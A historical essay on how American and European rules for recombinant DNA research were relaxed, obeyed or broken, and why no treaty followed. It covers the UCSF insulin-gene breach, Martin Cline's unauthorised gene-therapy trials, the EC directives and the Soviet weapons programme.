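The NIH incorporated the Ascot recommendations into the 1979 version of its guidelines with few changes. That version also suggested that people who wanted special precautions for an experiment should have to justify them from then on.

This shift in the burden of proof mattered as much as many of the data. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that researchers can show that the polio virus causes paralysis, but cannot show that it will never cause the common cold. Similarly, an experiment can reveal a hazard in gene splicing but can never prove that there is none. Thin data therefore tend to keep restrictions in place if the advocates of an experiment have to demonstrate its safety, but lead to lighter rules if the advocates of precaution have to demonstrate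 a hazard. New evidence made it more reasonable to move the burden, but how much uncertainty the public should accept remained a political choice.

The NIH left some of the burden of proof on those who wanted to relax the rules. Its director could still approve a change only if it posed "no significant risk to health or the environment", and he had to publish each proposal and invite comments before deciding.

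The revisions reduced oversight of most experiments before exempting many of them from the Guidelines. About 80 per cent of studies used E. coli K-12, and in January 1980 most of these became subject to lighter reporting requirements, though the Guidelines still covered them. After November 1980, about 85 per cent of permitted experiments needed only the lowest level of containment, and about 97 per cent no longer needed NIH registration or review. The large exemption came in July 1981 and covered K-12 and a few other hosts. An estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of experiments became exempt is therefore plausible from that date, but too high for any earlier one.

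In April 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell asked the RAC to go further and turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code, with no penalties for breaking it. Their plan would have lowered containment requirements for most experiments but kept the prohibitions. A working group rejected a voluntary code. Baltimore offered a compromise in September, and the RAC's amended version replaced the remaining prohibitions with warnings, for instance against cloning toxin genes.

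In December, Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group, proposed an alternative that would keep the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and still require advance approval for certain experiments. The RAC chose her version by 17 votes to 3 on 8 February 1982, and the NIH published it that April. By then Congress was no longer close to passing a law and American companies were competing for the first products, so it would have been a good moment to abandon the rules. The committee instead kept control of the experiments that members still thought might be dangerous, which suggests that outside pressure was not the only reason for relaxing the rules.

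### How one country's relaxation led to another's

The rules on viral DNA show how the process worked across borders. EMBO's criticism shaped the French draft, which, along with Tooze's testimony, helped bring about the Ascot meeting. The European Science Foundation's Liaison Committee endorsed its conclusions in May 1978. The NIH could then relax its rules knowing that European bodies agreed. In December 1978 the EMBO committee welcomed the American revision and recommended it to Western Europe.

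After the May meeting, *Nature* reported that the NIH had tried to "mislead" the Europeans about its coming revision. Tooze called the article "stupid and destructive" and said that the NIH had been more open with the committee than almost any national body in Europe. The European Science Foundation wrote to the journal to say that relations were good.

After the new American rules took effect, France, Switzerland and Sweden relaxed theirs to match, and British industry wanted Britain to do the same. In February 1980 the EMBO committee called for "a radical simplification" that would separate the few possibly hazardous experiments from the great majority.

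Scientists who wanted countries to adopt common rules complained about the stricter ones instead of asking the looser countries to tighten theirs. Each time one country relaxed its rules, researchers elsewhere therefore had a new example to cite. Each country could also reasonably treat the others' decisions as expert opinion, but the same small group advised several of them, so similar rules in five countries did not amount to five separate assessments of the risk.

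Countries felt pressure to match looser rules elsewhere, but some restrictions remained. Japan kept tight limits on large cultures for several years, the Dutch rules stayed strict, and the RAC kept its compulsory review. The pressure was strongest for experiments that most specialists already considered safe.

### Whether the evidence explains the timing

The RAC started its revision in January 1977, five months before the Falmouth workshop, so the workshop was not the only reason for it. If Fredrickson was right that the RAC had consulted too few experts on infection, much of the evidence that changed the rules was new to molecular biologists but already familiar to specialists on gut bacteria. That still fits the explanation that evidence led to the relaxation, but a better-chosen committee might have written lighter rules for K-12 from the start.

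The delay until 1979 had more to do with procedure. Competition was already intense in 1977, and the scientists were already very confident about K-12, but new rules still had to go through hearings and legal review. The later relaxations for K-12 came after both polyoma tests and several more years of experience. That evidence would probably have led to them without any pressure from Europe, though perhaps more slowly.

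The rules for viral DNA were a different case, because the NIH relaxed them before either polyoma test was in print. It proposed new rules in September 1977, and two months later the EMBO committee still thought the viral levels too high. By the end of 1978 the NIH had adopted most of what Ascot recommended. In between came the French draft, the December hearing and the opinion of virologists at a workshop that Tooze had helped to organise. One opponent had sued to stop Rowe and Martin's experiment, and the court did not rule for the government until March 1978, after Ascot had made its recommendations. The virologists' reasoning was good, and the tests later supported it. But competition probably explains why the NIH reopened the question when it did and why it did not wait for the results.

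The evidence on other hosts had a similar gap. In April 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the risk experiments had all used one genus of bacterium, and suggested that yeast and *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, might need their own assessments. That July the NIH exempted K-12 and a few other hosts. NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions Under Section III-F-6*, from a later version of the Guidelines, lists yeast and *B. subtilis* alongside K-12. Even without a special test, the NIH had some evidence about yeast, because people have eaten baker's yeast for thousands of years. That evidence did not show how yeast might behave with a new gene.

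Historians have plenty of material for a closer test. Wright (2016) suggests in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that genetic engineering may be the best documented technology ever to come out of a laboratory. By 1983, the NIH's published record of its decisions filled seven volumes. The RAC's minutes and drafts from January to June 1977 would show what reasons its members gave for lighter rules before Falmouth. Rowe and Martin's laboratory notebooks and letters could establish whether the NIH privately knew their results before it settled the viral levels in December 1978. If it did, the case for competition would be much weaker.

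Private papers may reveal more about motive. On 29 October 1979, Fredrickson wrote three pages in his diary about exempting *E. coli* experiments (*Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*, 1979). The entry is in an archive folder labelled *Green Diary, 1979*, with letters that Wright and others sent that year to Fredrickson and to Patricia Harris, the cabinet secretary above him. The replies would be worth finding, as would notes of the meetings NIH staff held with drug companies in 1978.

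The most direct way to test whether evidence or competition with Europe was the main cause would be to list every type of experiment for which the NIH lowered its containment requirements. The list would record when relevant data became available and when a European country first allowed the work under lighter conditions. If the NIH usually acted soon after the data arrived, regardless of what European countries were doing, evidence was the main cause. Competition was the main cause if the NIH usually acted soon after a European country had, and did so for experiments that nobody had tested.

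## Whether laboratories obeyed rules that were not law

Most laboratories seem to have followed the NIH Guidelines. By 1981 officials knew of only a handful of breaches, and none is known to have endangered the public. But hardly anyone inspected the laboratories, and the known breaches came to light because someone told others about them or asked for documents.

### The pause and the interim rules

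Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 history for an American bioethics commission, found no known breaches of the 1974 pause except some in the Soviet Union that David Baltimore knew of. Irving Johnson of the drug company Eli Lilly recalled that the company also halted its recombinant DNA work until after Asilomar, although the scientists who called for the pause had no authority over companies.

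The pause was a fairly easy test of restraint because it was short and partial, and some of the people it covered could not yet do the experiments.

Restraint was harder to keep up once the pause ended. Fredrickson wrote that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements, by which he meant the interim rules, "were losing their hold on the scientists". He named no laboratory that had broken them, and he was defending his decision to issue the Guidelines before finishing the environmental study. But his worry was plausible, because scientists had by then waited more than a year for final rules and were competing for results.

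### The insulin gene at San Francisco

The best-documented breach took place at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where researchers were racing several other groups to copy the rat insulin gene in bacteria. Herbert Boyer's laboratory there had built a plasmid, pBR322, that made such work much easier. Its designers also expected it to pass less readily between bacteria, but it still needed the NIH director's certification.

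In mid-January 1977 the RAC provisionally approved the plasmid pBR322 but wanted more safety data before certifying it. Boyer called his laboratory from Miami with the news, and a colleague there called Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months. Ullrich thought the approval meant he could use the plasmid. He told William Rutter, the department head, who agreed to the experiment without checking. Peter Seeburg, another young researcher, used the same plasmid to copy the gene for rat growth hormone.

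On 4 February Ullrich and his colleagues learned that the director had not certified the plasmid, pBR322. According to the university's biosafety committee, they made no new clones after that date but kept growing and examining the ones they had. The committee found "no satisfactory explanation" for this. On 1 March an NIH official confirmed to Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory, that the plasmid was still uncertified. The next day Ullrich established that he had the insulin gene.

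Rutter then telephoned DeWitt Stetten, the NIH deputy director who had chaired the RAC when it wrote the rules. Rutter later testified that they agreed the laboratory should destroy the clones but not report the matter formally. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. After the NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, in April, he used it to copy the gene again. UCSF announced its success at a press conference on 23 May and did not mention the first attempt.

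The breach did not make the work more dangerous. Tests completed that May showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems available. Cook-Deegan describes pMB9 as less safe than pBR322. The NIH certified pBR322 on 7 July.

The chairman of the university's biosafety committee heard about the episode in May through a rumour from a laboratory technician. William Gartland, whose NIH office administered the Guidelines, apparently learned of it only in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, telephoned him. Wade published the story on 30 September, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings in November. The university and the NIH both investigated and took no further action.

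Much more came out 18 years later, in the University of California's lawsuit against Eli Lilly for infringing the university's insulin patents. Cook-Deegan reprints part of the trial judge's decision of December 1995. The judge found that the researchers had knowingly broken the Guidelines after 4 February and had kept DNA from the forbidden clones. Rutter and Goodman testified that they had destroyed all of it, but the judge did not believe them.

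The judge also found that the insulin sequences published in *Science* as the product of pMB9 had come from pBR322. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who had led a rival insulin group and was testifying for Lilly, compared the published fragments with the clones in Ullrich's notebook and found that they began and ended at the same points. Gilbert said one match might have recurred in a second experiment but the others would not have. Even Ullrich called one of the matches highly unlikely to be chance.

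Goodman's notes suggest a motive. In March 1977 he was negotiating with Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, and after one call he wrote: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

The trial judge refused to enforce the patent, partly because researchers who obeyed the rules might have lost the race to file. The Federal Circuit disagreed on appeal. In *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), it accepted that pBR322 "appears to have been used" but held that compliance with the NIH Guidelines would not have mattered to a patent examiner. The university still lost because its patent had not adequately described the human insulin gene. The breach itself did not lead to the loss of a grant or, in the end, a patent.

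Ullrich's first mistake is weak evidence about whether scientists were willing to obey, because he misunderstood a confusing procedure. The weeks after 4 February are better evidence, because experienced scientists knew the plasmid's status and kept working, and a senior NIH official helped to settle the matter informally.

### Other university cases

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had sat on the committee that developed the Guidelines but openly called the dangers "imaginary". In late 1977 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning group, requested his file under the Freedom of Information Act and found that the NIH had no formal agreement covering his experiments. The NIH suspended his grants for recombinant DNA work for five months while it and Harvard investigated. They concluded that his laboratory had never broken the safety rules, and nobody who worked there disagreed.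 Thomas had, however, misled Harvard's biosafety committee to hurry its approval of his laboratory. His case is some evidence that a scientist could think the rules foolish and still follow them.

The Office of Technology Assessment counted three known violations by April 1981, none of them a threat to health or the environment. The NIH had accepted that the first two were misunderstandings and was still investigating the third. In a 1980 case, the investigator's graduate students appear to have raised the first questions, and *Nature* reported that September that the affair had forced a resignation. Cook-Deegan, writing later, counted only two violations, at UCSF and in Martin Cline's experiments on patients. These counts are too small, and their definitions too loose, to calculate a violation rate.

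Informal evidence is less reassuring. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes a science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 and saw sloppy procedures. She wrote that among the younger researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". An August 1978 Senate report accepted that most researchers had been conscientious but found that others had "substituted their own judgments of safety for those of NIH". GMAG complained the same year about a minority of British molecular biologists.

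Allegations continued long after the NIH had relaxed most of the rules. In March 1990, the National Science Foundation received a complaint that no biosafety committee had approved the experiments described in a published paper (NSF Office of Inspector General, 2021). The paper reported giving organisms new properties that might cause harm if the organisms escaped.

### Martin Cline's patients

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the Guidelines deliberately. He hoped to treat inherited blood diseases by adding a working gene to some of a patient's cells and returning them to the body. In May 1979 he asked the university's human-subjects committee for permission to try. To avoid a second review under the NIH Guidelines, he later proposed using loose fragments of DNA instead of recombinant molecules.

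In July 1980, while UCLA's committee was still undecided, Martin Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. He had told both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he used it because he thought it more likely to work. He did not tell the Israeli authorities until afterwards. The committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished in Italy. Two weeks before the first treatment, he had applied to the NIH for a grant to test the method in mice, and had written that the design of human treatments "must await the results".

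Rumours spread among blood specialists. An NIH ethicist called Cline, who denied having done the experiments, and the NIH wrote to UCLA in September. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980), the university asked Cline to step down temporarily as a division chief while it investigated.

The NIH withheld $162,283, the next payment on the mouse grant. It required advance approval for Cline's future work with recombinant DNA or human subjects, and sent its report on the case to the panels that would judge his later applications. Cline appealed, arguing that the penalty was too harsh, that UCLA's review had been slow and inexpert, and that the Guidelines forced researchers into worse experimental designs. The federal Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalty in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982),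 finding that a faulty review process did not justify ignoring the rules.

This was a real sanction, but it is weak evidence that the NIH would punish a breach of the Guidelines alone. Cline had also broken federal regulations on human subjects, which had the force of law, and Cook-Deegan considers that the much more serious offence. When the researchers at UCSF broke only the Guidelines, the NIH imposed no penalty.

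### Companies outside the rules

The NIH could not use the threat of withholding grants against companies that received none. When NIH officials met company representatives in June 1976, the companies hesitated to commit to the Guidelines, partly because they worried about trade secrets. A company that asked the RAC to approve an experiment would have to describe it, and Fredrickson admitted that the NIH had only limited power to protect such information. In the Thomas case, an outside group had easily obtained a scientist's file.

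The NIH therefore relied on cooperation. Companies could register voluntarily, and one that wanted to grow more than ten litres could ask the NIH for an exemption, attaching the registration document it had filed with its own biosafety committee. NIH staff might then visit the plant, but only to collect information for their recommendations on large-scale work. The NIH's director told the RAC in June 1980 that the agency must avoid becoming a regulator. The committee had no expert on fermentation until January 1981.

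Most companies followed the rules, according to Johnson's briefing for Congress, and the Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that any had broken them. Companies had good reasons to comply, since a drug firm needed the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell its products and a scandal might have led to legislation binding the industry. But the Office's finding would be more convincing if an independent inspector had looked for violations. The Office itself called the Guidelines' treatment of commercial work their most significant short-term limitation.

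### Bills in Congress and ordinances in towns

In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that no existing law clearly covered all recombinant DNA research, and recommended a new one. Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas had introduced the first bill in February, and Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill on 1 April. The proposals ranged from licences for laboratories to a complete ban until somebody had assessed the risks.

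At first a law looked certain. Cook-Deegan writes that people at a National Academy of Sciences forum in Washington on 7 March were arguing over what a law would contain. Kennedy's bill cleared its Senate committee in July, and a House bill cleared two committees the following spring, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber. A narrower Senate bill of January 1980, which would only have required companies to notify the government of their work, also failed to pass.

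Several things stopped the bills of 1977 and 1978. Kennedy had radically rewritten the administration's bill, and its supporters disagreed about whether a federal law should prevent states and towns from setting stricter rules. Scientists led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, lobbied hard against the bill. Experts were becoming more confident that the work was safe, and the RAC had begun to add members from outside science. The first useful results, including the insulin gene that UCSF announced in May 1977, also drew attention to the benefits of the research.

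Legislators did not know in May how UCSF had obtained that gene. Cook-Deegan suggests that Congress might have passed a stricter law if they had, which is possible because the bills still had momentum. But Wade's article appeared while Kennedy's bill was awaiting a vote, and the Senate hearings that November did not revive it. The disclosure would have needed to come several months earlier and look deliberate to make much difference.

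While Congress hesitated, some states and towns passed their own laws. Ordinances like the one in Cambridge made the NIH rules legally binding on companies, but only locally, so a firm could avoid them by setting up in the next town.

The NIH rules and the local laws supported each other. A local council could adopt the Guidelines without writing its own technical standards, and the NIH could point to them as a reason not to ban the research. The risk that every town would have a different code also made scientists more willing to accept a national one. Fredrickson called the "Balkanization" of the research one of the most serious threats of the period.

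### Why most scientists complied

Cook-Deegan gives two main reasons for compliance. At first scientists were worried about the hazards, and later they understood that a breach could lose them public trust and threaten the research. Grants and colleagues' opinions mattered too. The cases partly separate these motives.

Worry about the hazards and the influence of colleagues' opinions best explain the 1974 pause. American scientists faced no formal penalty for breaking it, and Congress was not considering a bill. By 1977 these motives had weakened, as many researchers no longer believed in the danger.

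The NIH could withhold funding from researchers who broke the Guidelines, but this threat was weaker in practice than on paper. The NIH froze Thomas's grants over missing paperwork and punished Cline, so researchers could not dismiss it. But the UCSF researchers faced no such penalty, and the threat cannot explain why companies without federal grants followed the rules, if they did.

Peer pressure could discourage violations, but it could also encourage them. Cline's reputation suffered more than his budget, and Cook-Deegan writes that, more than 15 years later, few molecular biologists would have failed to recognise his name. Competitors and junior colleagues also had reasons to report a violation. At UCSF, however, competitors had pushed the people closest to the work to hurry, and they kept the violation to themselves for months.

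Fear of legislation made scientists organise. On 23 February 1977 NIH officials invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed bills, including the heavy penalties, and many of them were soon appealing to Congress. Fear of legislation also gave scientists a reason to comply, since one scandal could have brought on a law that everybody in the field disliked. But it gave a laboratory that had already broken the rules more reason to hide it. Rutter and Stetten agreed not to make a formal report in March 1977, when the bills were at their most threatening. Their reasons are not on record, and the timing alone does not prove that the bills influenced them.

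The threat of a federal law faded during 1978, shortly before the NIH relaxed the Guidelines, so scientists were only briefly under strict rules they considered pointless without fearing a harsher law. Cook-Deegan thought heavier or less flexible rules would probably have led to more breaches.

### Breaches that left no trace

| Case | How it came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| UCSF, 1977 | A technician's rumour, then a reporter | No penalty |
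| Harvard Medical School, 1977 | A freedom of information request | Grants frozen for five months; no safety breach found |
| University case, 1980 | Graduate students' questions | A resignation |
| Cline, 1980 | Rumours among specialists | One grant payment withheld; conditions on other grants |

None of these cases began with an NIH inspection, since the agency did not routinely inspect laboratories below P4. The Office of Technology Assessment drew "no firm conclusions" about compliance, because a short list of violations could mean either that scientists obeyed the rules or that nobody noticed when they broke them. Four known cases would imply about 40 serious breaches if one in ten became known, or about 400 if one in a hundred did. These fractions are illustrative, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

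The local committees might have known more. A fifth of their members had to come from outside the institution, and their minutes were open to the public, though their meetings could be closed. But many of the other members were the investigators' colleagues, and the UCSF committee learned the full story only after the press had reported part of it.

Until November 1980, institutions had to send the NIH a document for the 15 to 20 per cent of experiments that seemed riskiest, describing the work and certifying that it met the Guidelines. NIH staff could use these documents to spot violations and to compare how strictly different committees read the rules. After the NIH abolished this requirement, it depended mainly on laboratories and their committees to report their own significant problems.

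Scientific papers are not reliable evidence of compliance. If the trial judge was right about UCSF, the published account named a permitted plasmid in place of the forbidden one, and two official inquiries missed the substitution. The lawyers found it because a valuable patent gave them a reason to search the laboratory's notebooks and files. Historians could look for similar discrepancies by comparing other laboratories' notebooks with their published methods, and committee minutes with grant files. They could not recover the most ordinary lapses, such as a researcher opening a culture on the bench instead of in a safety cabinet, and university files could not reveal anything about secret weapons work.

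## Why no treaty followed and what was agreed instead

Each check on laboratories described so far came from within a single country, whether from a funder, a safety inspectorate, a local committee or a reporter. Governments never negotiated a treaty on gene splicing in the laboratory, although several lawyers urged them to. They did agree on other matters. In April 1977, at the height of the dispute, 29 states met in Budapest and produced a treaty about micro-organisms.

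The Budapest Treaty concerned patents. A growing number of countries required anyone patenting a new microbe to leave a sample in a special collection, so an inventor who applied in several countries had to pay for several deposits. Russell reports that Britain proposed a remedy, and under the treaty a deposit in one recognised collection counts in every member state. According to Teichmann, 18 states had joined by 1983. By contrast, differences between laboratory safety rules caused no such expense to trade in 1977, because there was almost nothing to sell yet. Governments and scientists also had reasons to avoid a binding text.

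### Why governments and scientists preferred national rules

Governments had insisted on national control from the start. In 1975 Britain supported EMBO's advisory committee only on condition that it left regulation to national governments. British officials thought the European Science Foundation, which research councils ran, a better forum for international coordination than the European Community. One education official told Russell he was relieved that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, had played so little part. A world treaty would have had to come from a body with nearly universal membership, and the usual view in Whitehall was that such bodies found it too hard to agree.

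The national schemes also differed in ways that had little to do with biology. Britain relied on a workplace safety law and gave seats to trade unions, while Switzerland left public health to its cantons. By 1980 the European Science Foundation's committee favoured the revised American containment levels but would not formally recommend them, because it had concluded that no single set of procedures could suit such different domestic politics.

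Scientists also objected that a treaty would lead to new laws in many countries. A state that promises other states to control all its laboratories needs legal power over companies, and in the 1970s few governments had that power for gene splicing. American scientists had just fought off such laws in Congress, and Cassata and de Chadarevian found that EMBO's committee opposed them in Europe. In April 1980 Lord Ashby, who had chaired Britain's first working party on the subject, asked ministers to remind other governments that scientists had raised the alarm themselves and had behaved responsibly ever since, "without dictation from Governments" (Hansard, 1980).

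### The World Health Organization and COGENE

The lawyers preferred the WHO as the sponsor of a treaty, but its relations with the molecular biologists had begun badly. Martin Kaplan of the WHO tried to get invited to Asilomar, but Paul Berg thought the organisation too bureaucratic and preferred to deal with the International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of scientific unions and national academies.

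In June 1975 a WHO advisory committee recommended weighing the hazards and benefits of gene splicing in the same way as those of any other research on microbes. A WHO report the next year argued that nobody could write recommendations, national or international, that covered all research projects. Its most useful idea was an emergency plan, under which the WHO would keep a register of experts, laboratories and isolation units, and would arrange for specialists, patients and samples to cross borders quickly if a dangerous organism escaped. The plan would have filled one of the gaps that the lawyers complained about. But at a WHO symposium in Milan in 1978, speakers stressed how safe the techniques were, and some regretted the Berg letter.

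*Biosafety worldwide*, from the Belgian reference site biosafety.be, gives the WHO a larger role, stating that the NIH wrote its 1976 Guidelines partly in response to a WHO request. But the letter it cites is dated 27 December 1976, six months after the Guidelines came out, so this letter, at least, cannot have prompted them.

The International Council of Scientific Unions set up its own Committee on Genetic Experimentation (COGENE) in October 1976, with members from both sides of the Cold War, including the Soviet Union. COGENE ran training, collected studies of the risks and surveyed national rules. An early COGENE report, which Teichmann cites, counted 17 countries with guidelines, and a COGENE survey of July 1979 supplied the later list of 28. In 1978 the committee's risk group reported that "no risk unique to recombinant DNA research has been identified". The British academic Edward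 Yoxen called COGENE "a pressure group for minimal regulation". Its conference at Wye College in Kent in April 1979 did little to rebut this criticism, since only three of the 143 participants were journalists and the best-known scientific critics were absent.

The WHO and COGENE each thought the other should take the lead on safety. The WHO's 1976 report suggested that advice might be centralised through the scientific unions or EMBO. In September 1980 COGENE stated that biological safety "would be a function of WHO". Neither wrote guidelines for gene splicing, and governments could have ignored them if they had. In January 1986, according to UNIDO, three United Nations agencies were still coordinating their work on the subject through an informal working group.

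The table sets out the main international texts in order of date.

| Year | Text | Legal force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–80 | Advice from the WHO and COGENE | None | Risks, training, laboratory safety |
| 1977 | Budapest Treaty | Treaty | Deposits of microbes for patents |
| 1978 | European Community draft directive | Never adopted | Notification and approval of gene splicing |
| 1982 | European Community recommendation | Not binding | Notification of gene splicing |
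| 1984 | Council of Europe recommendation | Not binding | Notification, in a wider group of countries |
| 1986 | OECD recommendation | Not binding | Uses in industry, farming and the environment |
| 1990 | Two European Community directives | Binding on 12 member states | Contained use of modified microbes; release and sale of modified organisms |
| 2000 | Cartagena Protocol | Treaty | Movement of living modified organisms between countries |

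### The directive that became a recommendation

The European Community came closer than anyone else to binding rules for laboratories. It could adopt a directive under its existing treaty, so national parliaments would not have to ratify a new one. A directive obliges member states to reach a stated result but lets each choose how. In January 1977 the European Commission, which proposes Community laws, invited the heads of the national advisory committees to Brussels. They raised few objections to a directive as long as it was not too detailed.

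The Commission took almost two years to submit a draft. Its proposal of December 1978 would have required every laboratory to notify a national authority before starting recombinant DNA work. All but low-risk work would also have needed approval, which the authority would have had 90 days to grant or refuse. Member states would have reviewed the directive at least every two years. Even this draft would not have given Europe a single safety standard, because each country would still have set its own containment levels, as the Directorate General for Research & Documentation's *Note on Community action and national legislation concerning recombinant DNA work* (1982), a briefing for the European Parliament, points out.

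By the time the Commission had a draft, the Falmouth and Ascot meetings had taken place and the NIH was about to relax its rules. The Commission had borrowed heavily from the British system just as GMAG was replacing its method of judging risk. British trade unions welcomed the draft, but British industry, a House of Lords committee, France and Denmark opposed it. In the Lords in April 1980, Lord Avebury argued that Europe should match the American rules because multinational companies would "tend to go where the regulations are least onerous". The minister, Baroness Young, agreed that the draft was too restrictive.

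In July 1980 the Commission gave up on a directive and proposed a recommendation, which has no binding force. The European Commission's *Draft Council Recommendation concerning the registration of recombinant DNA (desoxyribonucleic acid) work* (1980) gave three reasons:

- American and European tests for certain suspected hazards had come out negative.
- Nobody had reported a single contamination or accidental infection, despite a great amount of work around the world.
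- European researchers had immediately followed the precautions that their national committees proposed.

The Commission added that national rules already tended towards "a certain uniformity", and that a detailed law would mainly slow research. The European Science Foundation's committee had reached a similar view of the national rules that year. The Commission's first two reasons rested on evidence that other people could examine, but it cited no inspections to support the third.

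It still wanted each country to keep a register of the work. Nobody had been able to test the long-term effects of modified microbes that escaped and survived, and a register would help officials trace the source if harm appeared years later. The draft asked governments to require laboratories to give notice before starting work and to describe the safety-relevant parts of the experiment, the precautions and the staff's training. In November 1981 the European Parliament's environment committee voted nine to eight against a call to return to a directive. The Parliament could only give an opinion, and the member states' ministers adopted the non-binding text as the *Council Recommendation of 30 June 1982 concerning the registration of work* (Council of the European Communities, 1982). Its preamble describes harm as a "very unlikely event".

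The choice of a recommendation over a directive mattered in Britain. By early 1982 its inspectorate had stopped insisting on advance notice of low-risk experiments, and laboratories could report them up to 12 months late. Britain could ignore the recommendation, but a directive would have forced it to bring back a requirement that its own safety officials had found unnecessary.

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with more members than the Community, also chose recommendations. Its Parliamentary Assembly asked in *Recommendation 934* (1982) that national rules continue to converge, "albeit by different routes". According to the Council of Europe, its ministers recommended notification of recombinant DNA work in 1984, after hearing that some member states still had no rules.

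### Binding law after the fears had faded

In July 1986 the OECD, whose members were mostly wealthy industrial countries, went further in rejecting special laws. Its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Safety Considerations* stated that there was "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on recombinant DNA organisms. It advised companies to use low-risk organisms wherever possible and to handle them under what it called good industrial large-scale practice, which meant only minimal containment for most products.

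The OECD was more cautious about organisms meant for farms or the open environment, because methods of judging their risks were less developed. It wanted an independent review of each case, with testing moving gradually from the laboratory to a greenhouse, then to a small field trial and finally a large one. It thought general international guidelines for these uses were premature. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but members are expected to do their utmost to follow them. According to the OECD's *Recommendation on the Safety of Recombinant-DNA Organisms*, this one was still in force in April 2023, when delegates were discussing a revised draft.

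Less than four years after that recommendation, the twelve members of the European Community, all of them also OECD members, passed specific legislation. They were building a single market, and according to biosafety.be, differing or absent national rules hindered the sale of genetically engineered products across borders. In November 1988 a British minister told the House of Commons that the safety regime "must also be international" (Hansard (1988)).

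The Community adopted two directives on 23 April 1990, fifteen years after Asilomar. The first covered the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms in laboratories and factories, and gave twelve countries their first binding common rules for gene splicing in the laboratory. It set a minimum, so a country could impose stricter rules. The second covered the release of modified organisms into the environment and their sale. Countries could not set their own rules in this area, because differences would have distorted trade. Both directives required a risk assessment and a system of notification and authorisation.

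Falling estimates of risk are a good explanation for the failure of the first draft directive, but they probably don't fully explain why Europe had gone without binding law. The later directives succeeded even though specialists were at least as confident about laboratory work in 1990 as they had been in 1980. The directives' success owed more to trade and to new outdoor uses. By 1990, companies had products to sell, and researchers wanted to release modified plants and microbes outdoors, where the hazards were less well understood.

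The history of the contained-use directive supports the scientists' fear of rigid law. Many people in the Community soon recognised that its procedures did not match the risks. The Commission began a review in 1993 and proposed changes in December 1995. Member states agreed on a version a year later, but the amendment became law only on 26 October 1998. The revision took about five years, twice as long as the NIH's first revision, which scientists had found intolerably slow. A worldwide treaty that set containment levels in its main text would probably have taken even longer to amend.

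### A treaty on shipments

In January 2000 governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an addition to the Convention on Biological Diversity. It is a treaty, but it deals mainly with living modified organisms sent from one country to another. Before the first shipment of an organism meant for release, such as seed for planting, the importing country must receive notice and give its consent.

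The consent procedure does not apply to laboratory organisms going to contained use under the importing country's own standards. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* (Beeckman and Rüdelsheim, 2020), a review of safety rules around the world, explains that senders must still identify these organisms as modified and enclose instructions for safe handling, storage, transport and use. The Protocol also has articles on assessing and managing risk, but it does not specify what kind of room a university should use when it clones a gene and keeps the bacteria in its own building.

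The treaty has affected some laboratories indirectly, because it led Japan to replace its research guidelines with a statute. The United States, where such guidelines began, has not joined.

### Whether ordinary laboratories needed a treaty

There is little sign that a treaty would have prevented any harm from ordinary gene splicing. In 1980 the Commission knew of no accidental infection, and UNIDO's study, written for a 1986 meeting, found no evidence of harm to people, animals or the environment.

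Because no accidents occurred, the gaps in liability and emergency planning that had worried the lawyers also went untested. The WHO's emergency arrangements were only a plan, but work with *E. coli* K-12 was very unlikely to require them.

Smallpox, a more dangerous germ, offers a stronger case for international powers. The WHO already had doubts about the smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University before the fatal outbreak of 1978. In 1977 it told the professor in charge that, because the safety standards were weak, it would not make his laboratory one of its collaborating centres. This in effect meant the end of smallpox research there, yet the WHO gave him $7,500 for his research the same year, and he hurried to finish while he could. The WHO had no power to close the laboratory. The university and the British health department did, but according to Russell, the WHO did not inform them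 of its correspondence with the professor. A treaty could at least have obliged the WHO to tell the government what it knew.

### The Soviet weapons programme

Governments did have treaties on biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also banned developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it allowed work with dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes. By 2025 the convention had 188 parties, according to Imperiale and Casadevall. It has never had a verification system, partly because a biological weapons programme is harder to identify than a nuclear one. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

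The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the convention's official texts, with the United States and Britain. Around the time it joined, its leaders greatly expanded a secret biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. According to the reports that Grace cites, the programme's recombinant DNA work included making microbes more resistant to antibiotics, one of the first things the Berg letter had asked scientists everywhere not to do. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the work had continued in breach of the convention.

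The Soviet Union had looked cooperative from outside. It had sent scientists to Asilomar and had a representative on COGENE. Teichmann notes that the compulsory Soviet safety guidelines made violators "legally answerable", which neither the American nor the British rules did explicitly.

The pressures that made most Western laboratories comply could not work on the Soviet weapons programme, because they depended on someone discovering violations and on scientists having something to lose. The programme's scientists worked in secret, and the state that would have had to punish them was also their employer.

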